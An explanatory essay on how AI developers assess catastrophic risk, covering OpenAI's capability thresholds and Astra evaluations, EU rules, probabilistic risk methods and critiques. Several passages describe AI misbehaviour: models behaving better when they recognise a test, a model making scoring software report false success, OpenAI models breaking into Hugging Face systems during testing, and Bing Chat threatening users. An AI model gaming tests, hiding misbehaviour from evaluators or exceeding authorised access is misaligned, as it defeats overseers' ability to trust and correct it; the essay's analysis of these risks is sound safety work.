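People use the phrase "risk assessment" for several activities. Suppose a college for locksmiths wants to know whether its graduates are a danger to the public. It could give each graduate a capability score by handing them 40 locks and counting how many they open. It could set a threshold rule that anyone who opens more than 30 must register with the police. Or it could make a risk estimate of how many burglaries the graduates will commit each year and how much they will steal. For the risk estimate, the college would need the scores, but also how many graduates are dishonest, how many houses have alarms, and how many of the burglars would have broken in some other way without the training.

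OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, routinely score their new models and apply threshold rules to them, but published probabilities of harm are still unusual. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, found that public attempts to estimate AI risk were largely limited to measuring capabilities. They object that a capability score is an input to a risk calculation and cannot be its result.

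Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of the same model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The underlying abilities are the same, but a criminal with access to Mythos could presumably do more harm.

### How OpenAI sets a threshold

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards or restraint. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI research. It is concerned with "severe harm", which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

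OpenAI has two levels for each kind of ability. A model reaches "High" if it could significantly increase an existing danger, for example by helping people with only basic training to make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it could create a danger with no ready precedent. Both levels describe what a model can do, not the probability that anybody will be hurt.

OpenAI runs automated tests to find out whether a model has reached a level, and compares the results with pass marks it calls indicative thresholds. It may then commission slower investigations by human experts. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, reviews the results and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. The policy says the decision also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so test scores alone do not determine it.

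The biology tests for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, show how much judgement goes into putting risk into numbers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests for the High level. The pass mark for three of them is roughly the score that one human expert in five would beat. The fourth tests tacit knowledge, which people usually learn only by working in a laboratory. Its pass mark is the score a person would get by giving the experts' most common answer to each question. Astra refuses some questions because OpenAI trained it not to help with dangerous biology, so the company also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

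| Test | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes three of the four tests if refusals are counted as correct, and two if they are not. On the 60-question tacit knowledge test, this adjustment adds about 16 correct answers. Counting refusals this way is a sensible caution if a criminal might find a way round them, but it gives an upper limit on the model's knowledge rather than a measurement of it. As a precaution, OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High, and added that laboratory studies might eventually change that conclusion.

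The pass marks for the Critical level in biology are less firmly based. In one test, the model has to predict how small changes to a human protein will affect its function. OpenAI chose a pass mark of 0.60, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. It says that setting such a mark is difficult and calls its approach preliminary. Astra scored 0.40, low enough that a slightly different pass mark would not have changed the result, but a future model that scored 0.58 would be much harder to judge.

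### The decision about Astra's hacking ability

The threshold for cybersecurity had more immediate consequences. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Hardened systems have strong added protections against attack. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on such targets given only a general goal.

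On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that this assessment was preliminary and did not classify Astra as Critical. OpenAI nevertheless paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use in which the model could act by itself.

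Astra achieved a perfect score on a public test in which a model must turn known browser flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra's training data included some of these flaws, because in one case Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used another that it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two previously unreported flaws during the test.

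Experts at OpenAI also asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised the work for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

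Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. This conclusion required judgement, because a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" systems, and Irregular's results leave room for doubt about how well Astra can attack the best-protected ones. OpenAI resolved the doubt in favour of the stricter rating, even though it had some reason to avoid that rating because it wanted to sell the model.

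### From the rating to the safeguards

Under the 2025 policy, OpenAI was supposed to halt development of any model that reached the Critical level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In practice, OpenAI announced Astra's rating and said it believed the safeguards were sufficient on the same day. The company had shown most of its restraint earlier, when a Critical rating was only a possibility. It had also paused some training for two weeks after other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test in July. It restarted a large training run on 28 August.

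The policy therefore influenced OpenAI's actions but did not specify in advance exactly which safeguards would be enough. OpenAI was still rewriting the policy in August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

OpenAI chose safeguards meant to stop criminals from using Astra and to stop Astra from attacking systems without permission. The company trained the model to refuse more requests and added software that watches its reasoning and actions. At first it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI warned that these checks might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

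OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It considered three disasters in particular: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and a breach of international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. Its published account does not give a probability for any of them, with or without the safeguards.

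The account does include measurements of individual safeguards. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests written to get round its training, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra's safeguards could still stop fewer than 91.5% of attackers, because an attacker can try more than once. If each such request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, somebody who tried ten of them would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. However, OpenAI ran this test without the other safeguards, and one answer is far from enough to cause a disaster. To turn the refusal rate into a risk, an analyst would have to know how often attackers try, how often the other safeguards catch them and what they can do with the answers they get.

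### Probabilities, categories and levels nobody can rule out

Anthropic also describes risk in words. In July 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 said that the company had assessed its more capable model, Fable 5, as posing "very low alignment risk". Alignment risk is the risk that a model acts against its developer's or users' intentions. The card also said that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties of this kind. A reader comparing this risk with a reactor's would have to guess whether "very low" meant one in a hundred or one in a million.

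The main statements in these documents are of different kinds.

| Statement | Kind |
|---|---|
| OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical | A level that the evidence does not exclude |
| Astra "meets" the Critical threshold | A category of ability |
| Astra refuses 91.5% of a set of hacking requests | A measured frequency in a test |
| The safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | A judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable |
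| Fable 5 poses "very low" alignment risk | A category of risk |

The phrase "cannot rule out" can be a good basis for a safety rule. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence. A developer with this rule does not have to wait for proof of danger before it acts. However, the phrase applies equally to a possibility judged 5% likely and one judged 60% likely, so it gives little help in deciding how much a precaution is worth.

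Categories also depend on where the company sets the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Claude Opus 4.8*, criticised Anthropic for changing its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic had previously asked whether a model could significantly help people who wanted to make them. The new threshold requires that the model be able to replace the scarce expertise of world-leading specialists, which Mowshowitz calls strictly harder to reach. If he is right, a model that met the old threshold could fall below the new one without being any less dangerous.

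OpenAI has since added more steps to its process. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before its public release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. At each stage, reviewers decide whether the protections are "sufficient" for what the model can do and what it can access.

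### What the European code asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closer to requiring a risk estimate. Companies that sign it agree to work out how their models could cause large-scale harm and to estimate the probability and severity of that harm. The estimate can be a range of percentages and a sum of money, but a company may instead use a label such as "moderate", or a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high impact".

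OpenAI's governance framework publicly summarizes how the company follows the code. OpenAI says it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from losing control of a model. It is still developing a method for estimating the harm from manipulation, such as election interference. The governance framework covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident.

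OpenAI also says that, where practicable, it estimates these risks with tiers that describe what a model can do. The highest tier for cyberattacks is worded almost the same as the Critical threshold. Classifying a model's abilities may therefore be largely enough to satisfy a rule about estimating risk, and the public cannot tell from the tiers how likely OpenAI thinks a disaster is.

### Building a probability from scenarios

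Some researchers want AI developers to use the methods of the nuclear industry. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) proposes a version of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for AI models.

Their assessors start with a long checklist of what the model can do, what it knows and what it can access, such as the internet or a company's files. They ask how each item could contribute to harm, so that they also consider dangers that are not yet widely discussed. They then trace the steps between the model and the harm. For example, a criminal might get past a model's safeguards, use the model to find a flaw in an electricity company's computers, break in and cut off the power to a city.

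The assessors next collect evidence about each scenario from tests, experts and earlier models, and use it to choose one band for the likelihood of the harm and another for its severity. The bands are wide, for instance a factor of ten, because Wisakanto and colleagues do not think anyone can justify an exact probability for an event that has never happened. The assessors write down their assumptions, and a software tool combines the results for all the scenarios into a report card.

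Touzet and colleagues describe a similar process but pay more attention to the calculation. After mapping a scenario, analysts ask experts, preferably ones who have practised on questions with known answers, for a probability and a range for each step. A computer can then draw a value for every step from the experts' ranges, multiply the values, and repeat this thousands of times to get a range for the probability of the whole scenario. Other techniques allow for steps that depend on one another, for example when the same weakness in a model makes two steps more likely. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers do this work, independent experts audit it, and regulators compare the results with a level of risk that society has decided to tolerate.

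Both groups want numbers for practical reasons. Touzet and colleagues argue that a list of scenarios without probabilities cannot help anyone weigh risks against costs and benefits. Wisakanto and colleagues complain that current assessments often rely on selective tests and unstated assumptions, and they want to put different kinds of evidence on a common scale. The ammonia exercise supports the case for writing assumptions down.

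Wisakanto and colleagues also admit serious limits. Engineers can calculate the reliability of a power grid from the failure rates of its generators and cables, but they note that nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts in this way. A model may also find a new way by itself to cause trouble. Wisakanto and colleagues compare assessing such a model to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running, and say that no current method can guarantee safety.

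Touzet and colleagues call AI risk modelling a field in its infancy. They say researchers still have to develop, among other things, a validated way of converting laboratory scores into real-world risk. They also looked at five other industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and found that all of them combine probabilities with firm requirements that do not depend on probability, such as the rule that no single failure may destroy an airliner. Developers cannot yet give comparable guarantees about AI models, because nobody understands the models' inner workings well enough.

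### Four uncertain steps

Uncertainty can grow quickly along a chain of steps, as a small calculation with invented numbers shows. Each number could be too high or too low by a factor of three.

| Step | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts to use the model for an attack, per year | 3.3 | 10 | 30 |
| Chance that the model gives essential help despite its safeguards | 3.3% | 10% | 30% |
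| Chance that the attack then succeeds | 3.3% | 10% | 30% |
| Chance that a successful attack causes severe harm | 0.33% | 1% | 3% |

Multiplying the best estimates gives 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one severe attack every 1,000 years.

If the errors in the four estimates are independent, some will probably be too high and others too low, so they will partly cancel out. The usual rule for combining independent errors in a product gives a total uncertainty of 3 to the power of √4, or ninefold in either direction. This assumes that each threefold range is equally likely to be wrong in either direction and covers about 90% of the possibilities. The result then ranges from one attack in 9,000 years to one in 111 years.

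If the errors all go in the same direction, the estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of 3⁴, or 81. The range now runs from one attack in 81,000 years to one in about 12 years.

Errors could easily be correlated. If the model is better at hacking than the tests suggested, more criminals will want to use it, more of their attacks will succeed, and the successful ones will probably do more damage. The experts may also have read the same reports and made the same mistake. Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such connections.

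If each band covers a factor of ten, the independent errors would spread the answer over about two bands and the aligned errors over almost four. Whether this matters depends on how much risk a government would tolerate. A government that would tolerate one such attack every 50 years could accept the model if the errors were independent, because even the high end of the range would be below its limit. If the errors might be aligned, it could not be sure that the risk was below its limit. A government that would tolerate only one attack in a million years could reject the model in either case.

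### What a measured input looks like

Experiments can replace some of the guesses. One of the most important inputs to estimates of biological risk is how much a model helps people with little training do laboratory work. Hong and colleagues measured this in a randomised trial of 153 novices, published in February 2026. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the ordinary internet. The researchers counted how many people in each group completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks.

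Only 5.2% of the people with AI did so, compared with 6.6% of those without it. That is about four people with AI and five without, so the difference is weak evidence of any effect. By a standard calculation, the true completion rate with AI could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly three times the rate without it.

The researchers got a more precise estimate by pooling the results of the individual tasks, since many people who did not finish the sequence completed parts of it. They estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have helped considerably, or even hindered people slightly. The trial is evidence against the idea that AI models of that generation could turn most novices into competent virologists, but it does not rule out that they helped.

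This is much better evidence than a multiple-choice test because the participants had to do the laboratory work themselves. The estimate is still uncertain by a factor of about 1.9 in either direction. If an analyst replaced one of the four threefold guesses in the earlier calculation with a measurement this precise, the total uncertainty would fall only from ninefold to about sevenfold, even with independent errors. The trial measured only success at laboratory tasks, so an analyst would still have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, whether they could obtain the materials and how many people they would harm.

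A larger trial would narrow the range, but reducing the uncertainty from a factor of 1.9 to a factor of 1.2 would take about 12 times as many participants, or roughly 1,800 novices. The trial would also have to be quick, because newer models soon replace the ones tested. Hong and colleagues published their results about half a year after the models they tested were current, and OpenAI released Astra seven months after that.

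## Whether the critique holds for advanced AI

Downer based his critique on machines that change slowly and that engineers test as physical objects. AI developers replace their models within months, and can copy a model and test it thousands of times in a day. These differences make a safety figure for AI harder to defend than a reactor's in some ways and easier in others.

### Who has applied the argument to AI

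Downer has worked on AI himself, though mainly on other questions. His University of Bristol staff page, *Professor John Downer*, lists projects he led on AI transparency and on regulating autonomous systems whose functions change over time. It also lists papers on construction drones and on a robot swarm for a public cloakroom. According to Responsible AI UK's *Transparency Regulation Toolkits for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, the transparency project dealt with British and European laws that will require organisations to disclose when and how they use AI. In *AI Regulation Proposals*, Krook, Downer and Winter reported that British regulators were short of technical experts on AI and urged the government to help recruit some. The FAA had a similar shortage when it delegated checking the 747-400's flight computers to Boeing.

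None of these projects is about the chance that a leading AI model causes a catastrophe. Downer claims in general terms that safety figures stop being usable when the stakes are extreme and feedback is sparse, but he argues this from the case of reactors. Applying his claim to advanced AI therefore extends it, and he might not agree with the conclusions.

In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy make a related argument. They apply Perrow's theory of normal accidents to AI systems and point out that these are already highly complex and becoming more so. In Perrow's theory, accidents result from combinations of small faults, so the researchers' warning does not depend on whether anyone can measure the risk. Braun and Zanotti (2026) come closer to Downer's subject in *Challenging the Cosmocracy of Certainty*, where they ask how a technology that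 undermines certainty ends up back inside "frameworks of calculable risk".

### Compared with jetliners and reactors

In Downer's account, predictions about jetliners come true because of service experience, design stability and recursive practice. AI models build up service experience quickly. A popular model may answer billions of requests, so if it gave dangerous advice to one ordinary question in a million, it would do so thousands of times, and somebody would probably notice.

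Gathering evidence faster through wider use does not help much with catastrophes, because the more people use a model, the safer each use has to be. Suppose people use a model a trillion times a year, and a government will tolerate one catastrophe in 1,000 years. Each use may then have at most a one in 10¹⁵ chance of causing one. By the 3/r rule, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 × 10¹⁵ uses without a catastrophe, or 3,000 years. If people used the model ten times as often, the evidence would arrive ten times faster, but the permitted risk per use would be ten times lower, so showing it would still take 3,000 years.

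Aviation avoids this problem because the public tolerates accidents. The FAA's limit for system faults would allow the world's jets four or five accidents a year, so regulators can check within months whether jets meet it. The public would not accept AI catastrophes at that rate, even if they made the risk easier to measure.

Most experience with AI is also irrelevant to the risk of serious misuse, because a billion requests for recipes and school essays provide little evidence about what happens when a criminal wants help attacking a power company.

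AI models have very little design stability. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, the month after its predecessor. According to the University of Bristol's description of one of Downer's projects, existing regulation of autonomous systems relies on "quasi-static design principles", which suit a machine that stays much the same after approval. Developers also change their models to give them new abilities. If a model could not break into an operating system, its clean record is weak evidence about the safety of a successor that can.

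A developer could reply that successive models share much of their training and many of their safeguards. Boeing made a similar argument for the 737 MAX. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company told regulators that a new subsystem had already worked well in a military tanker, the KC-46, and that this was sufficient evidence. But the MAX version of the subsystem had key differences that Boeing did not tell the pilots about.

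Recursive practice is still new in AI. Macrae (2021) argues in *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* that people who govern AI safety need to learn from air crash investigators. They have started to do so with self-driving cars. The NTSB investigated the 2018 death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, and it has investigated several crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. But investigation alone does not make a technology safer. In a separate study, Macrae (2021) notes that Autopilot drove a Tesla under the side of a truck in 2016, killing the driver, and that another Tesla crashed in the same way in 2019.

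Chatbots have had less scrutiny than aircraft. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, which sometimes threatened its users. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, complain that the company fixed the problem without publishing a report, so other developers could not learn the cause. Even a willing investigator would find the work harder than in aviation, because nobody can yet identify the part of an AI model that failed, as engineers could with the windows of the Comet airliner. A developer usually has to retrain the model and see whether the behaviour stops.

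| | Jetliners | Reactors | Advanced AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly experience | Tens of millions of flight hours | About 400 reactor-years | Enormous, but mostly harmless uses |
| Pace of design change | Decades | Decades, with many variants | Months |
| Learning from failures | Long-established public investigations | Few severe accidents to study | Few public investigations |
| Cost of repeating a test | High | Very high | Usually low |
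| Reacts to the test itself | No | No | Sometimes |

AI, like reactors, gives little feedback about the worst accidents. People disagree about how bad those accidents could be. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, say that a failed bridge will not kill a billion people, whereas nobody knows the upper limit for advanced AI. Kroll and colleagues reject talk of existential risk because they think it distracts from harm that real systems cause now, such as a hospital algorithm that underestimated the needs of Black patients. If the harms that matter are frequent and limited, regulators can count them and learn from them, much as they can with gas boilers. Downer's boundary matters only if a disaster at least as bad as a reactor accident is a real possibility.

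### Judgement inside the scores

AI scores look more like measurements than a reactor's accident rate does, because they come from tests that someone has run. But they can still depend heavily on decisions that the test does not settle. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

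The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and arithmetic cannot show which is right. Suppose a model is supposed to write a program but instead makes the scoring software report success. An employer would call that a failure, because there is no program. Someone worried about hacking might call it a success, because the model got around a security measure, which is the ability that worries them.

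In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation had to make the same sort of decision as the teams at the ammonia store, who had to choose how much pipe to count. The foundation sets puzzles that people can solve but that have been difficult for AI models. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on its ARC-AGI-3 test with the foundation's standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The foundation prefers the lower figure for comparing companies, since every model then gets the same help. A risk assessor might prefer the higher one, since a capable criminal would use the best software available.

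METR and ARC Prize at least published the alternatives, but a reader who saw only "11.3 hours" or "99.9%" would not know that there had been a choice.

Some researchers want to remove this judgement. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (Murphy and Matthews 2026) proposes 64 observable factors for companies that use AI. To assess the risk of a biased decision, a company would check whether anyone has tested for bias, how diverse the affected people are and how often such incidents have happened before, then add up the scores. It would not ask employees how likely a biased decision is. Murphy and Matthews present this partly as an answer to an American executive order that requires AI systems to be free from ideological bias. The order concerns what AI systems produce, and they extend it to risk assessments.

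The better argument for the list of 64 factors is that companies under pressure to launch a product tend to underestimate its risks. The list makes awkward facts harder to ignore, and other people can check the answers. It also resembles the simple formulas that did so well in Meehl's comparisons. But researchers checked those formulas against thousands of known outcomes, whereas somebody has to choose the 64 factors and their weights. If 32 equally weighted factors made up the likelihood score, the worst possible answer to one of them would change the score by only about 3% of its range, even if that answer revealed a fatal weakness.

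Scores can also measure something other than what their names suggest. Casper and colleagues cite a study of tests meant to show how harmless AI models were. Many of the tests mostly reflected the models' general abilities, so a developer could make a model appear safer by making it more capable.

The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* warns that the choice of test may decide in advance whether a model looks fit for release. It recommends a distinction that the Red Book, a 1983 American report, drew for chemicals. Scientists should say how large a harm is and how sure they are, and officials should decide separately how much of it to accept. For chemicals, this clarified disagreements but did not end them. Scientists still dispute how to extrapolate from large doses in rats to small doses in people, and the choice of assumption can change a risk estimate by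 orders of magnitude.

### When a model recognises the test

Engineers who test jet engines for bird strikes have to decide whether a chicken is similar enough to a cormorant, but an engine cannot recognise a test and change how it runs. In 2025 and 2026, several groups of researchers found that leading AI models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and that some behave better when they appear to recognise one.

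A model can respond differently to test questions without anything like human cunning, since such questions often have an artificial style and the model may have learned to distinguish styles of writing. Volkswagen's diesel cars did something comparable with simple software that detected an emissions test and reduced the exhaust fumes until the test ended.

More testing does not solve the problem. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one in 100 real tasks of a certain kind, but recognises 99.9% of the tests and behaves well in those. It will then fail only one test in 100,000. A tester who runs 10,000 tests has a 90% chance of seeing no failures, and would then conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 3 in 10,000, although the true rate for real tasks would be more than 30 times higher.

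A bad result can also be misleading, because a model that treats a realistic test as a game may do things it would not do in a real situation.

MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* connects this to an older distinction in engineering. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, though pieces in this series represent only their authors' views.) A flat tyre is an evident failure because the driver notices it at once, while a flat spare is a hidden failure because she may not find out until she needs it. Researchers sometimes give a model a tempting opportunity to deceive them, and if the model takes it, they have made a failure evident. But if the developer then trains the model until it passes that test, they can no longer use the test to determine whether the model has learned to be honest or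 to conceal its dishonesty.

Researchers can make their tests more realistic, look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it has detected a test, or try to suppress that detection inside the model. They can also examine records of real use, as investigators exposed Volkswagen by measuring its cars' exhaust on the road. These methods help, but somebody still has to judge whether the remaining differences between tests and real use matter, including whichever differences the model has detected.

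### Ten thousand clean runs

Even a model that cannot recognise tests may fail too rarely for testers to observe a failure. The National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings* quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich as saying that machine learning researchers have generally focused on average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. If a model completes 10,000 test runs without a dangerous failure, the 3/r rule allows a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000. At that upper rate, a billion uses would produce 300,000 dangerous failures.

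*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) proposed concentrating tests on situations where a trained system is likely to fail, which can reveal failures that random tests miss. For example, a simulated car might meet an icy bend on one trip in 10,000, crash on a fifth of those trips, and never crash anywhere else. Its true crash rate would be one in 50,000 trips. A tester who simulated 10,000 random trips would have an 82% chance of seeing no crash. Simulating 1,000 icy bends instead would produce about 200 crashes, and the tester could multiply that one-in-five rate by the frequency of icy bends to estimate the overall crash rate.

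The second tester needs to know that icy bends are dangerous and how common they are. The 2018 method searches for the dangerous situations automatically, but it assumes that testers can sample situations at the rate they occur in real use. That assumption is plausible for a simulated road but much less so for a chatbot, since people can type anything and attackers will search for whatever works.

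Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. They estimated the probability that each request would produce a dangerous answer, rather than only recording whether the model gave one. This probability is tiny for most requests. They then looked at how the largest probability grew as they considered more requests.

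In a simplified example, the worst of 100 requests might have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the worst of 1,000 a one-in-100,000 chance, and the worst of 10,000 a one-in-10,000 chance. If the pattern continues, the worst of a million requests will have a one-in-100 chance. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts worked on up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested, for several kinds of harmful behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry.

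This answers part of the critique, because the researchers checked their predictions against larger samples, which nobody has been able to do for core melts. But a thousandfold extrapolation from 10,000 tests reaches only ten million uses, and a billion uses is a hundred times more. The method also needs test requests that resemble future ones, and testers have to say in advance which behaviour they are looking for, so it cannot forecast a kind of failure that nobody has defined.

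Asking a model how it would behave is a poor substitute for observing its behaviour. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that, of the cases that fit a question's description, only a few unusual ones may produce the most severe behaviour. A model that answers by imagining cases that fit the description is likely to miss these.

### Three critiques with different conclusions

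People who agree that AI developers have too little evidence of safety disagree about what should follow. Collman and colleagues want more numbers. They reviewed the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and found that the companies often wrote as if their tests revealed everything a model could do. They illustrated this by inserting the missing words into the policies. For example, where Anthropic had written that a safety standard was "appropriate" for its current models, they added "we believe". OpenAI has since replaced the version they reviewed, but the same complaint would apply to any policy that treats a test result as an upper limit on a model's abilities.

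They want companies to publish an estimate of the total risk, including an allowance for unidentified dangers. The MIRI engineer cites NASA as a model. It accepts a one-in-270 chance of killing the crew on a mission, although about 1% of crewed launches have failed. People can make that comparison because NASA published its limit. He also mentions the physicist Arthur Compton, who decided he would leave the atomic bomb project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was above three in a million. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5–10%, depending on the question's wording.

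Compton could rely on a calculation from known physics, while the survey collected opinions about machines that do not yet exist. Comparing the two numbers shows how much more worried the AI researchers were, but their estimate is still not a measurement. Collman and colleagues would probably accept this, since they say the number may be a guess as long as companies show their reasoning. Downer objects to guesses that gain the authority of measurements, so the two positions are closer than they look.

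Kroll and colleagues would spend less effort on the model and more on the company. They argue that in disasters such as the 1986 Challenger space shuttle explosion, people inside the organisation already knew of the hazard and failed to act on it. Good test scores for a component do not establish safety, because an accident can happen even when every component works as specified. They recommend senior staff responsible for safety, clear records of who decided what, and rewards for employees who habitually look for problems.

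This explanation differs from Downer's, in which an epistemic accident comes from a danger that nobody could reasonably have known about. The remedies differ too, because an employee who is free to object can pass on a warning about a rubber seal but not about a fault that no one has imagined. AI companies presumably face both problems. Organisational reform has the advantage of not requiring a risk calculation, though someone still has to decide whether the reformed company is working as it should.

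Casper and colleagues worry that governments will demand too much evidence before they act. They quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote that estimating the probability of a disaster from artificial general intelligence is "not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. Downer makes a similar argument about reactors and concludes that restraint may sometimes be necessary. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude nearly the opposite, that governments should not commit themselves based on speculative estimates.

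The lack of a reliable number does not settle whether developers should have to show that a model is safe or critics should have to show that it is dangerous. Casper and colleagues give a reason not to put the whole burden on the critics. Challenger's nine successful flights before it exploded encouraged engineers to neglect warnings, although nine successes can rule out only a failure rate above about 28%, at 95% confidence. A government that waits for evidence of disaster may likewise get none until the disaster happens.

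### What defenders of AI assessment can reply

It would be unfair to accuse every AI evaluator of presenting guesses as facts, because AI assessors often state their uncertainty openly. OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" a dangerous level of hacking ability in Astra, and METR described its June results for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. The chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was much less cautious about WASH-1400.

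The caution tends to disappear when a company reaches a decision. OpenAI gave no probability or range when it declared Astra's safeguards sufficient. Somebody had to judge that uncertain results were good enough, and outsiders cannot tell how much doubt remained.

Defenders can also point out that AI tests are easy to repeat. Researchers can test 10,000 copies of a model in a simulated power company, whereas engineers cannot run thousands of real reactors to failure. Several teams could test the same model separately, as in the ammonia exercise, and they could usually rerun one another's tests to find out why their results differed. This makes AI scores much easier to audit than a reactor's accident rate. Repetition reduces random error and uncovers faults that developers can fix, but it does not correct a mistake that all the tests share, such as an unrealistic simulation.

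The strongest reply is that leaving out numbers can hide disagreement. Two reviewers who both call a model's risk "low" could sign the same report without discovering that their estimates differ by a factor of 10,000. If they had to write down numbers, they would at least know they had something to discuss. This is a good reason to collect numerical estimates, but it does not justify averaging the two and reporting the result as the risk.

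### Whether a safety case moves the judgement elsewhere

Safety cases are meant to address these difficulties by replacing a score with an argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as stating a safety goal, the conditions of use, the argument that the system meets the goal and the evidence for each claim. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. Many industries adopted safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, because companies had been following design rules without thinking about whether the result was safe. OpenAI has also called for safety cases.

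A numerical target can easily return. As an illustration only, Buhl and colleagues sketch a case in which a model must have less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. By the 3/r rule, supporting this from experience would take 30 million years of safe operation. They rely instead on an "inability argument", that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried. To use invented figures, if there is a 1% chance that the tests missed a dangerous ability, and a model with this ability has a 1% chance per year of causing such an event, the yearly risk is one in 10,000, a thousand times the target.

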